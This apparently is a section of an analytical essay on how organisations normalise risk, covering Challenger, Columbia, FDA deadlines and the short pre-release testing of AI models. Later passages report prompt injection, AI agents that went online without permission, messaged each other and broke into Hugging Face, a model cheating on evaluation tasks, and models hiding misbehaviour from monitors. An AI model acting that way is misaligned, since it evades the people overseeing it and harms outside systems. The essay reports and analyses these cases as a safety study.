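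Both organisations knew the new leak check had a drawback. Higher pressure blew holes in the putty protecting the rings, and the holes concentrated the hot gas into jets. As the pressure rose in two steps from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage in the nozzle joints rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. The higher pressure was justified because putty could hide a bad seal at low pressure. But engineers now had a familiar explanation for the damage, which probably made each new case less alarming.

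NASA also lowered its standard for the backup ring. Its rules required a second working seal. In December 1982, Marshall accepted that the backup might not seal once the joint had opened, and reclassified the joint as one whose failure could destroy the shuttle. Headquarters then waived the requirement, less than a week before the next launch. Many managers still believed that the backup would work in all but the worst cases. In February 1985, headquarters was told that the latest damage was acceptable partly because of "redundancy", even though NASA had officially stopped counting on the backup.

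### Did the managers follow the rules?

Vaughan began her research expecting to find misconduct. The official report made it look as though "amoral, calculating managers" had acted recklessly, she recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. In the National Archives, she came to believe that the commission had misunderstood the language NASA's staff used, and that NASA had consistently followed a clear procedure for decisions. To Mulloy, for example, a "launch constraint" was a problem he had to address at every launch review until someone solved it, although the term sounds like a ban on launching. Vaughan concluded that the accident resulted from "mistake, not misconduct".

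On this account, people missed the danger because they were doing their jobs in the normal way. Her later chapter *System Effects* points out that the shuttle was still experimental and that many of its parts behaved unexpectedly on every mission, so a scorched O-ring did not stand out. The warnings were also irregular. After the erosion of 1981, NASA recovered the boosters from six of the next seven flights and found no erosion in their field joints.

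Not everyone accepted this. Fox News' *Space program pioneers testify in shuttle probe* reports that the former shuttle manager Robert Thompson told a 2003 hearing that erosion on an O-ring, where there should be none, "is an obvious thing". According to Dunar and Waring's *Power to Explore*, the Rogers Commission had concluded that managers knew or should have known about the hazard and failed to prevent a predictable accident. The sociologist Charles Perrow objected that Vaughan puts too much weight on culture and too little on power, since some people at NASA and Thiokol could overrule others.

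The commission's own record contains good evidence for these objections. Several engineers saw the danger. In July 1985, Roger Boisjoly wrote to Thiokol's management that a similar failure in a field joint could cost human lives, and by December his colleague Robert Ebeling thought the company should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seals. Ebeling said so to other members of the seal task force but, as he told the Rogers Commission, "not to the right people".

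Not everyone seems to have followed the rules, either. NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to the level above, but managers at that level apparently never heard of this one. Marshall's written definition of a constraint allowed a launch only if the problem was solved or there was good reason to think it would not occur on that flight. Nozzle joints kept eroding throughout the autumn. In January 1986, staff mistakenly closed the problem in the tracking system, so it did not come up as an open constraint at Challenger's launch review.

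Vaughan is more convincing about motives than about rules. Mulloy's testimony makes it hard to believe he thought he was gambling with seven lives. He had laboratory results and an explanation for each new kind of damage, and he kept asking for reviews. But Vaughan's theory explains the night before the launch less well. By then Thiokol's engineers had stopped accepting the risk, at least in the cold, and their managers overruled them, so Perrow's point about power applies.

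Vaughan also developed her theory from a case that ended in disaster. Shuttle engineers accepted many other anomalies, most of which never hurt anyone. Measuring how dangerous the process is would require also counting the cases in which an organisation relaxed a standard and was right to do so.

### Foam strikes before Columbia

Replacing staff might remove calculating managers, but a process that works through ordinary rule-following can survive the change. In February 2003, 17 years after Challenger, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia and another crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had fallen off the external fuel tank during launch and broken open the left wing.

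The shuttle's original design allowed for neither burnt O-rings nor foam debris. Columbia came back from the first shuttle flight in 1981 with so much debris damage that technicians had to replace more than 300 heat-resistant tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later found foam loss on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable images. Because the shuttles kept returning, engineers came to treat the damage as a repair job between flights.

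In October 2002, a large piece of foam came off the space shuttle's external tank and dented one of the boosters. NASA had classed earlier foam losses from the same spot as "in-flight anomalies", which it was required to resolve. This time, managers under schedule pressure only assigned someone to study the cause, and they flew two more missions before the answer was due, the second of which was Columbia's last flight.

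The board found that before both accidents, engineers and managers had reinterpreted evidence that the design was not working as expected until it seemed acceptable. Vaughan told the board that the problems from the time of Challenger "have not been fixed", UPI reported. The board then asked her to take part in its work, so its agreement with her theory is not independent confirmation. The foam record is stronger support because NASA created it before anyone was looking for parallels with Challenger.

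### What 24 successful flights could prove

The Rogers Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol accepted growing risks apparently because they "got away with it last time". Feynman compared this to Russian roulette. The comparison is a little unfair, since a successful flight is some evidence of safety, though much weaker evidence than it feels.

Suppose that each launch independently has the same probability *p* of ending in disaster. The chance of 24 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁴. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

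(1 − *p*)²⁴ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 11.7%.

After 24 flights without a loss, the record alone could not rule out that about one launch in nine would kill the crew. The rule of three, a common shortcut that divides 3 by the number of trials, gives a slightly higher limit of 12.5%.

Feynman reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the engineers were right, the shuttle still had a 79% chance of completing its first 24 flights without a loss, so that record was almost no reason to prefer the managers' figure. NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to show with 95% confidence that the risk was below 1 in 100,000.

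A single success gives a group even less information. If reviewers think a 1% and a 10% risk per flight are equally likely, their average estimate is 5.5%. They should lower it to 5.3% after one success and to 1.8% after 24, so a long record does justify some confidence. But this holds only if the flights are alike, and none of the 24 had been nearly as cold as Challenger's last. The calculation also treats each flight as only a success or a failure. O-rings in nozzle or field joints had eroded on 12 of the 24 flights, which gave the reviewers some reason to raise their estimate.

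### Experiments on near misses

People tend to count such flights as successes. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, define a near miss as an event in which chance helped avert a failure. In one experiment, participants judged a fictional manager who had cut corners on an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version of the story, but the mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated the one whose mission failed lower.

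In another experiment, participants drove a simulated rover on Mars. They learned that a severe sandstorm was 95% likely and that such a storm would have a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. Everyone saw the same failure data, but Dillon and Tinsley told only one group, in an extra paragraph, that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. Three quarters of that group drove on, compared with 13% of the other group.

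Both groups said that they understood the risk to be 40%. Surviving several storms gave the first group a reason to lower that estimate, but it instead became more comfortable with the same danger. In the launch formula, *p* stayed the same and the cut-off rose. No real rover was at stake, so the experiment does not show how large the effect would be in a launch review with lives or careers at risk.

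The effect also depends on how people interpret a near miss. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin studied this in a later paper, whose abstract Schneier reproduces in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015). People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risk, but the effect reversed when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The nozzle joint of April 1985 fitted both descriptions, because the backup ring had held but the primary ring had failed completely.

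### Telling learning from drift

A group sometimes needs to relax its standards, because some of its first guesses are bound to be too strict. But to the people involved, drift looks much like learning, because in both cases they meet a surprise, collect data and revise what they expect. Three questions help to distinguish them. Did the group change the standard openly, so that everyone who relied on the old one knew? Did it have new evidence about the risk, beyond the fact that nothing had gone wrong? Did it set the new standard before it knew the result it would use that standard to judge?

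The decision of March 1984 does fairly well on the first two criteria. Headquarters knew about the erosion, and Thiokol had done a calculation and a laboratory test. The decision fails on the third because Thiokol and Marshall set the limit of 0.090 inches after they had found the erosion they used it to justify. The decision of February 1985 also fails on openness. Thiokol warned in an 18-page analysis that cold made leaks of hot gas more likely, but the version that reached headquarters was a single page that did not mention temperature.

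Taken literally, the third question is too strict, because most engineers learn that a limit is wrong when a result violates it. But when a group relaxes a standard, it can write down which future result would prove the new one wrong. If NASA had recorded in 1984 that erosion above 0.090 inches in any joint would ground the shuttle, the 0.171 inches found in April 1985 would have stopped the flights, or at least forced someone to overturn a written commitment. Mulloy's explanation about rings that never seal would then have been a request for an exception.

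These questions are a rule of thumb, and an organisation that badly wants to launch can usually produce some new evidence. They are most useful to someone who can see the dated documents. A public inquiry collected thousands of pages of such documents about the space shuttle, but outsiders rarely have anything similar for AI.

### Prompt injection and the disaster that has not come

In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in an essay called *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. His main example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, such as a web page or email, and the model obeys them. Companies know their models are vulnerable to this, yet give them access to private data and let them act on it. Rehberger argues that these companies mistake the absence of a successful attack for security.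 Writing about the essay, Willison (2025) said he had long wondered whether anyone would care about the problem before it caused real economic harm.

A month later, Simon Willison used himself as an example in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* (2026). He wrote that he runs coding agents with almost unlimited rights on his computer, and that each time nothing bad happens he thinks "oh, it's fine". He predicted a "Challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents within the year, but said he had made some version of this forecast every six months and had been wrong every time.

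The analogy to NASA is weaker for the many AI products that never had a rule that a model must resist prompt injection before release. NASA had a written standard that ruled out erosion, and investigators could trace how that standard weakened from one review to the next. The developers of these AI products accepted a known fault from the start, which may be reckless but is not drift. To show drift, Rehberger would need to find a company that once required more protection and gradually came to accept less.

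Some of the evidence from 2026 also suggests that the models have improved. In June, Willison described a public challenge in which about 2,000 people tried to extract a secret from an AI assistant by email and failed in all 6,000 attempts. He thought this didn't guarantee that a more skilled attacker would fail. In August, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in most plans for its coding agent. In this mode, software rather than the user approves most of the agent's actions. Anthropic cited a study in which 1,053 paid testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, while auto mode would have blocked 89%. In prompt injection tests that it had commissioned from an outside firm, none of 720 attempts succeeded.

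By the same arithmetic as for the shuttle, 720 failed attempts put the upper bound on the success rate at about 0.4%. But the attempts came from only 72 scenarios, and if those within one scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the bound is closer to 4%. Neither figure covers an attacker who looks for something the testers did not try. Later that month, Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that worked 80% of the time by his count. Willison agreed with a reader that it was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed an attacker's instructions. Users may therefore still be at risk even if the test result is sound.

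Anthropic's change of default shows signs of both learning and drift. Anthropic announced the change and had new evidence that the old safeguard, a tired human clicking "OK", worked badly, which suggests learning. But before the results came out, its staff had told Willison that almost everyone in the company already used auto mode, and his account mentions no score that Anthropic had fixed in advance as good enough. The new default may well be an improvement, but staff seem to have adopted auto mode before they had the evidence for it.

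The break-in at Hugging Face is closer to Vaughan's cycle. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that AI agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. In early July the agents' activity brought down a shared software service. OpenAI opened a security incident, blocked a known route, rebuilt the service and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. By July 8 the agents were back on the internet and had a new message board, and within days they had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

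There was a warning, an official response, a repair and a restart. But OpenAI writes that the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, and people cannot knowingly accept a risk they have not heard of. Their lack of knowledge better fits another part of Vaughan's explanation. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005) describes this as the dispersion of knowledge into silos. The blogger Linch, in *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, warned that the normalisation of deviance will set in at AI companies unless they draw red lines in advance. The advice is sensible, but OpenAI's account does not establish that deviance had already become normal there. That would depend largely on what the team that saw the agents online in May thought of it, and whether anyone recorded that it was acceptable.

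## How deadlines change testing and judgement

A company with a release date may have little time to investigate an odd finding. A fixed date can distort a launch review in three ways: people run fewer tests, they use less of what they already know because they concentrate on whatever seems necessary to finish, and stopping looks worse because of what the company has already spent or announced. In the launch formula, the first two effects make the group's estimate of *p*, the chance that the system isn't ready, less reliable. The third raises *D*, the loss from a needless delay, though not always for good reasons.

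These three effects usually occur together. NASA's records from the year before it lost the shuttle Columbia contain signs of all of them.

### The date NASA would not move

In 2002, much of NASA was working towards a shuttle launch on February 19, 2004. The shuttle would carry Node 2, the part that would complete the American core of the International Space Station. The station was late and over budget, and NASA had to show the White House and Congress that it could keep to a plan. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) found that the date was realistic when managers first approved it, and that they had assumed they could move it for a good reason.

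Technical problems then delayed several flights, but the final date stayed the same, and NASA had to fit ten launches into less than 16 months. Every month, the managers of the shuttle and station programmes told NASA's administrator how many days of margin they had left before the Node 2 launch, which typically took up more than half of their slides. Headquarters also sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date.

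The programmes made up time partly by testing less. Managers cut back some tests planned at the Kennedy Space Center, reduced required inspections of the shuttles' structure, and skipped or deferred other tests they had once called requirements. Training slipped too. Seven flight controllers lacked current certification during Columbia's last mission, and five of them were scheduled to work on the next one.

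By December 2002, the schedule had no margin left. One of the managers' slides put the most probable launch date between March 19 and April 19, 2004, but still gave February 19 as the target. NASA was therefore accepting extra risk for a date that its managers did not expect to meet.

The schedule may also have affected how managers judged the foam that hit a booster in October 2002. The next shuttle had to leave by early December, or the station crew would exceed the 180-day limit on their stay and Node 2 would be late. At the launch review on October 31, a manager presented a slide with reasons it was safe to fly, including that the design of the foam ramp had not changed, which was wrong, and that experienced people had applied the foam, which did not make it less likely to fall off. NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that no foam would come off this area. CAIB later found that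 foam had come off there on about 10% of all missions.

The reviewers agreed to call the foam an "accepted risk", and the shuttle flew. Linda Ham, a senior shuttle manager, attended the review and did not question the reasoning. In January 2003, with Columbia in orbit after its own foam strike, she reread the slides and wrote that the rationale "was lousy then and still is". Even then, most of her questions were about whether the foam would delay the next launch. She could evidently see the flaw, but she had not pointed it out when doing so might have stopped a flight.

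It is harder to show that the date caused this. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) concluded only that the date "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the foam, and NASA had accepted foam damage under many earlier schedules. But the schedule had almost no slack when managers stopped classing foam losses from this spot as anomalies.

According to *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003), CAIB's chairman, Admiral Harold Gehman, said that every manager denied there had been schedule pressure, while every worker reported a lot of it. The board believed the workers, whose accounts fit the slides and the screensaver. The managers may have been sincere, since someone who asks for a few more days of margin does not see all the small cuts made to produce them.

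### What groups overlook when time is short

Experiments can separate time pressure from the other factors at NASA. In *Group Decision Making* (1999), the psychologists Janice Kelly and Steven Karau had groups of three choose which of two cholesterol drugs a company should market, varying the time pressure and the members' initial preferences. Those preferences strongly influenced the final choice, and time pressure made decisions better or worse depending on what those preferences were. Kelly and Karau argue that a group in a hurry concentrates on what seems most important for finishing and neglects the rest.

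This habit helps a group when its first impression is correct but harms it when members need to hear something new. A launch review with an announced date is probably at risk, because most people arrive expecting to launch and perhaps only one or two know the fact that could change the others' minds. But the volunteers in these experiments had no product or career at stake, so the size of the effect in a real review is unknown.

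### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The closest real-world test comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs. Until 1992 it had no deadline for these decisions. Congress then let it charge drug companies fees, which paid for more staff. In return, the FDA had to finish nine out of ten reviews within six months for the most important drugs and within 12 months (later ten) for the others. If it fell short, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars.

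*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) explains why a deadline could lead even a careful agency into bad decisions. Without a deadline, a wrong launch is usually easier to notice than a needless delay, but a deadline makes the delay visible first. Everyone can see at once that a review is late, while the damage from a bad approval is uncertain, hard to measure and slow to appear.

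The deadlines affected when the FDA made its decisions. Carpenter and colleagues examined 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, the FDA approved pending drugs in the sixth month at about eight times the rate in the fourth month and almost twelve times the rate in the eighth. Before the deadline existed, approvals were less common in the sixth month than in the fourth or the eighth.

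Researchers and the FDA have disagreed about whether the drugs approved at the last minute were also less safe. In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14% of drugs approved just before the deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs. They counted a problem as severe if the drug received a "black box" warning on its label or left the market. The FDA could not reproduce these figures. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that FDA official Douglas Throckmorton also objected that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline.

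That summer Carpenter published a correction. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the new figures were 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% of 226 others. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA had missed many as well.

The correction weakened the result but did not remove it. An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. The original percentages give an odds ratio of about 5.3, and the corrected ones about 3.4. But the corrected percentages represent few drugs, 13 of 88 (15%) in one group and 11 of 226 (5%) in the other, so the true ratio could plausibly lie anywhere between 1.5 and 8. If four of those 13 drugs belonged in the other group, the ratio would drop to 1.7, which could easily be chance. The two sides must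 also have sorted the drugs differently, because 88 out of 314 is 28%, far from a vast majority.

In the 2012 paper, Carpenter and colleagues studied 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease each one treated, its novelty and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to receive a black-box warning later (odds ratio 3.27) or to be withdrawn for safety reasons (odds ratio 6.92). Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the data still contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious factors that might explain the link. After cleaning the data, they found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA and so had an interest in defending the agency, but that does not make the corrections wrong.

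Differences in how hard drugs are to judge may confound this result. Reviewers may approve the easy drugs early and still be arguing about the doubtful ones when the deadline arrives. The doubtful drugs would then have had more problems whenever they were approved. Carpenter and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing drugs approved close to the deadline with drugs that the FDA had approved at a similar stage of review before it had deadlines, and found a similar pattern. Errors in the data could still affect that comparison.

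Records of the FDA's advisory committees suggest that deadlines leave less time for the last stage of deliberation, when reviewers settle the wording of a drug's label and the plans for managing its risks. Reviewers might then have had the relevant evidence but not the time to work out what to tell doctors. This explanation is plausible, but much less certain than the effect of deadlines on timing.

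### Why it gets harder to stop

A group can have all the facts it needs and still be reluctant to stop. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the psychologist Barry Staw asked business students to play an executive dividing up a company's research money. Some students chose which of two divisions would get the first $10 million, while others were told that a predecessor had chosen. Staw then told them how the chosen division had performed since, and gave them another $20 million to split between the two.

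Students who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million in further funding. Those who had inherited the same bad choice gave about $9 million, as did students whose own choice had turned out well. The students put the most money into a failure they were responsible for, perhaps to prove that they had been right. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment.

Staw's experiment was a role-play with individuals and no deadline, so it is only indirect evidence about launch dates. It suggests that the executive who announced a date may be a poor judge of whether to keep it. At NASA, the Node 2 date had become a test of the agency's credibility, and workers earned praise for every day of margin they found. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board observed that nobody wanted to be the one to stand up and say "We can't make that date."

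Some of the reluctance is reasonable. Suppose a company has spent $40 million on a product and promised it to customers by Monday. The money is gone whether or not the company launches, so it should not affect the decision. The harm from breaking the promise does belong in *D*, because it occurs only if the company delays. But the company could have avoided that harm by waiting to announce a date until the tests were finished.

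### How long outside evaluators get

The best public record of time pressure in AI launches is how long developers give outside evaluators to test a model before release. These evaluators include METR, a nonprofit that measures what models can do on their own, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, at least 20 business days for evaluation is "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods".

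miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, has collected the periods that developers and evaluators have disclosed. Many come from system cards, the documents that developers publish with a model to report its tests and known risks. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so single entries could be wrong. A copy of METR's own page on Longterm Wiki supports the figure for GPT-4.5.

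The table below includes a selection from that list and two newer models. It lists access and testing separately because an evaluator who receives a model 12 days before release may test it on only a few of those days. CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, SecureBio tests for biological risks, and Apollo Research tests for deception.

| Model | Date | Evaluator | Access before release | Time spent testing |
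|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Not stated |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | Not stated | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | From 4 weeks before release | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | Not stated | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | One week | At least 2–3 days of attacks on the model |
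| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | One week | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Apollo Research | From 12 days before release | Less than 12 days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | Not stated | 8 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | METR | Not stated | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | Not stated | 3 days |

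Only GPT-5's testing period comes close to 20 business days, or four weeks. METR received a first version exactly four weeks before the release, but its evaluation took three weeks, and it is unclear whether its access lasted until release day. The other disclosed periods are shorter, but this does not mean that the developers broke a rule. GPT-4.5 and o3 came out before the code, and the code describes 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations, not as a minimum for all.

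The figures do not show a steady decline either. METR had only six days with OpenAI's o1-preview back in September 2024. Evaluators also do different work, and many companies do not disclose how long testing lasted.

A short test can find a serious fault, but a clean result from one is only weak evidence that there is no such fault. Suppose a fault would turn up on average once in 200 hours of expert testing, and the team does eight hours of testing a day. The team would have an 11% chance of finding the fault in three days and a 55% chance in 20. If the launch group put the chance of such a fault at 10% beforehand, a clean result should lower that to 9% after three days, or to 4.8% after 20. If the group will launch only when the chance is below 5%, it could launch after the longer test but not after the shorter one.

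Apollo has been similarly cautious about its own results. It gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. It tested GPT-6 Astra for three days and found low rates of misbehaviour. But according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo did not consider this substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because its time was limited and the model often recognised it was being tested.

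Testers may also be able to do much less than a week of work in a week of access. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, reports that researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limits. Some testers said they now got days where they used to get weeks. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed these problems to companies granting access voluntarily, which means evaluators "have to stay on their good side".

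More time would not solve every problem with testing. METR (2026) could read GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited reasoning, but the model cheated so often on its tasks that METR could not say with confidence how capable it was. Counting cheating as failure, METR estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person about 11 hours, but this rose to more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR also worried that future models might learn to hide misbehaviour from their developer's monitoring. To check this, evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release test does not give them however long it lasts.

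### Shortened tests at OpenAI

Reports that OpenAI was shortening its safety tests go back to the first release of GPT-4o in May 2024. In the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch* (2024), members of the safety team said they had squeezed their tests into one week to meet the launch date. One of the staff who worked on the most serious risks said this was "just not the best way to do it". Windows Central reports that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew the safety results. A party is easy to cancel, but planning one suggests that people already regarded the launch as settled.

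OpenAI answered that the launch had been stressful but that it "didn't cut corners", and that it had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. That counts in its favour, since a smaller release is a sensible response to unfinished tests. According to miclchen, outside testers had been trying various versions of the model since early March. But the Safety Advisory Group had little time at the end to analyse the results.

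In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* compares six months of testing for GPT-4 with days for o3. METR's work on o3 took two or three weeks, so at least one tester had more than a few days.

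OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The reply has some merit, because in the example above, software ten times as fast as a human tester would raise the chance of finding the fault in three days from 11% to 70%.

Automated tests can find only the kinds of fault someone has thought to test for. Running OpenAI's existing tests faster would not have exposed the sycophancy in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

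Skilled testers can also find problems quickly. AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting around GPT-5.5's safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed this, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration. Whatever the reason in this case, a fixed launch date leaves the least time for checking repairs, because those checks come last.

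The most direct evidence of a release date overriding a safety concern is a September 2026 New York Times report about two OpenAI employees. They had emailed top executives, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures. Months after the warning, OpenAI's models breached outside systems during testing. The Times had seen the messages, according to Business Standard's reprint of the report, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

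Emails written before the breaches are better evidence than later recollections because the writers didn't know how things would turn out. OpenAI said its model had been running unmonitored because the company underestimated it. Executives may well have underestimated it, but the emails show that they had also been warned and had responded by citing a deadline.

The emails do not show how long better monitoring would have taken or whether it would have prevented the breaches. But OpenAI paused part of its training after the breaches, so any time it had saved earlier was probably not worth the delay.

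### When a deadline is worth keeping

Deadlines also do some good. The FDA's average review time fell from 33 months to 19 between 1991 and 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The deadlines do not explain the whole drop, because the new fees also paid for extra reviewers. But saving 14 months matters to someone who needs the drug, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that the benefits of faster decisions may outweigh the harm they describe. CAIB considered aggressive schedules "often a sign of a healthy institution", provided that somebody monitors their effect on safety.

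Testing also has diminishing returns. In the earlier example, the first 20 days give a 55% chance of finding the fault, and another 20 days add only 25 percentage points. Without a deadline, a cautious group can always think of one more test, while users go without a product that may be better and safer than the one they have. The developer's staff also have to spend time supporting long outside evaluations.

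The FDA's deadline, unlike most launch dates, is for a decision, so the agency can meet it by turning the drug down. NASA could keep its date for Node 2 only by launching, and an AI company that has announced a release date can keep it only by releasing. If the FDA's reviewers really did make worse decisions under pressure, they did so even though they could say no on time. A company that announced a date only for its decision would keep much of the discipline of a deadline and could still decide not to release.

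Evaluators could also start earlier, during training. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo, wrote on X that release is no longer the important barrier to harm. Earlier testing would also move some of the work out of the crowded last weeks before launch, but evaluators would be testing an unfinished model. The Decoder quotes a former OpenAI employee who called it bad practice to test earlier versions than the one users get. OpenAI answered that those versions were nearly identical to the final model, which would be much harder to claim about a model halfway through training.

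## What live demos show and what they hide

Companies often announce a release date on stage while demonstrating a working version of the product, or something that looks like one. Such a demo can affect a go or no-go decision in two ways. The people watching, who may include the managers who will later decide, judge readiness from a few tasks that went well, which lowers the group's estimate of *p* in the launch formula. The company also makes a public promise, which raises *D*, as an announced date does.

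Staff at the MIT Media Lab summed up the pressure to give demos as "Demo or die!" The sociologist Rosental (2019), in *Formuler des promesses technologiques à l’aide de démos*, studied how a team there and another at a Silicon Valley software firm prepared their demos. He considers demos an important way of making promises about technology.

### The demo as theatre

In *Tech*, a collection of studies on demonstrations, Eckel, Ernst and Schröter (2023) borrow the term "theatre of use" from Wally Smith, who interviewed people experienced in demonstrating software to large organisations. The presenter acts out a scene in which somebody uses the product, and the audience judges from it how the product would work in real life. According to Smith, this can mislead the audience when presenters simulate or exaggerate a function, follow a route through the software that happens to work well, or trade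 on their own credibility.

In the same collection, Rosental describes a 2020 technology summit in Jerusalem with more than 23,000 registered participants. In a session called "Demo Theater: No Pitches, just Wow", a start-up presented a Wi-Fi box that also worked as a radar and could detect falls. The founder told the audience that something interesting was about to happen. A young actor playing an 80-year-old man then walked to a sofa, sat down, stood up and fell over. Screens showed a red dot following him around the stage, then an alert to his son's phone and a call for an ambulance. The scene took about three minutes.

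The audience saw the system detect one fall, by one man, in front of the box. A buyer would also want to know how many falls it misses, and how often it calls an ambulance because it mistook someone sitting down heavily for a fall. The three-minute demo could not show either. Yet Rosental found that potential investors used demos to decide whether to back a company.

Presenters can still control a demo when audience members take part. At the same session, volunteers tried software that gave exercise lessons through a webcam. The presenters had chosen the volunteers and guided them skilfully, which made the product look easy to use. Rosental compares this to a magician calling someone up from the audience.

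Demos can also influence official decisions. *Is Seeing Believing?*, a history of high-definition television, examines how the people setting its technical standards used carefully staged demonstrations from 1981 and 1982. In *Crash!*, Collins and Pinch (2002) discuss a 1984 British demonstration in which the state electricity board drove a train at 100 miles per hour into a container for spent nuclear fuel. Its chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, said on camera that people who still had doubts were "not going to be convinced by anything". But the crash tested one container in one kind of collision that the board had chosen.

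### What a clean run proves

Suppose one AI system succeeds at 90% of tasks and another at 70%, and that failing one task does not change the chance of failing the next. The better system completes a live demo of five tasks without a mistake 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and the worse one 17% of the time (0.7⁵). A clean run therefore favours the better system by about 3.5 to 1.

If the company instead records ten runs and shows the best, only one needs to be clean. The better system will almost certainly produce a clean run, and the worse one will do so 84% of the time (1 − 0.83¹⁰), so the ratio falls to about 1.2 to 1. The table's last column shows how confident a viewer should be that the system is the better one after seeing a clean run, if both systems seemed equally likely beforehand.

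| What the audience sees | Chance of a clean run at 90% | Chance of a clean run at 70% | Ratio | Chance that it is the better system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One live run | 59% | 17% | 3.5 to 1 | 78% |
| The best of ten recordings | over 99.9% | 84% | 1.2 to 1 | 54% |

A viewer who doesn't know about the other nine recordings will be far too confident. The live figure is also too high if failures tend to occur together. In the extreme case, all five tasks succeed or fail together, perhaps because they depend on the same network connection. The systems then pass 90% and 70% of the time, and the ratio is only 1.3 to 1.

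The calculation also doesn't account for how the tasks were chosen. If the presenters pick five tasks they know both systems can do, both will pass nearly every time, even live, so a clean run gives the audience almost no evidence of which system they are watching.

### Google's advertisement and video

A company may not check the answer even when it chooses the example. In February 2023, Google advertised its new chatbot, Bard, by showing it answer a question about which James Webb Space Telescope discoveries to share with a nine-year-old. Bard answered that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system, but another telescope had done so in 2004. Reuters reported the mistake on February 8, shortly before Google presented its AI plans at an event in Paris. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value that day.

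One false answer is weak evidence of how often Bard was wrong, but better evidence of how carefully Google checked its advertisement, because staff had as much time as they wanted to look up a single sentence. Google replied that the mistake showed the importance of rigorous testing, which it was starting that week with outside testers. The advertisement therefore ran before much of the testing.

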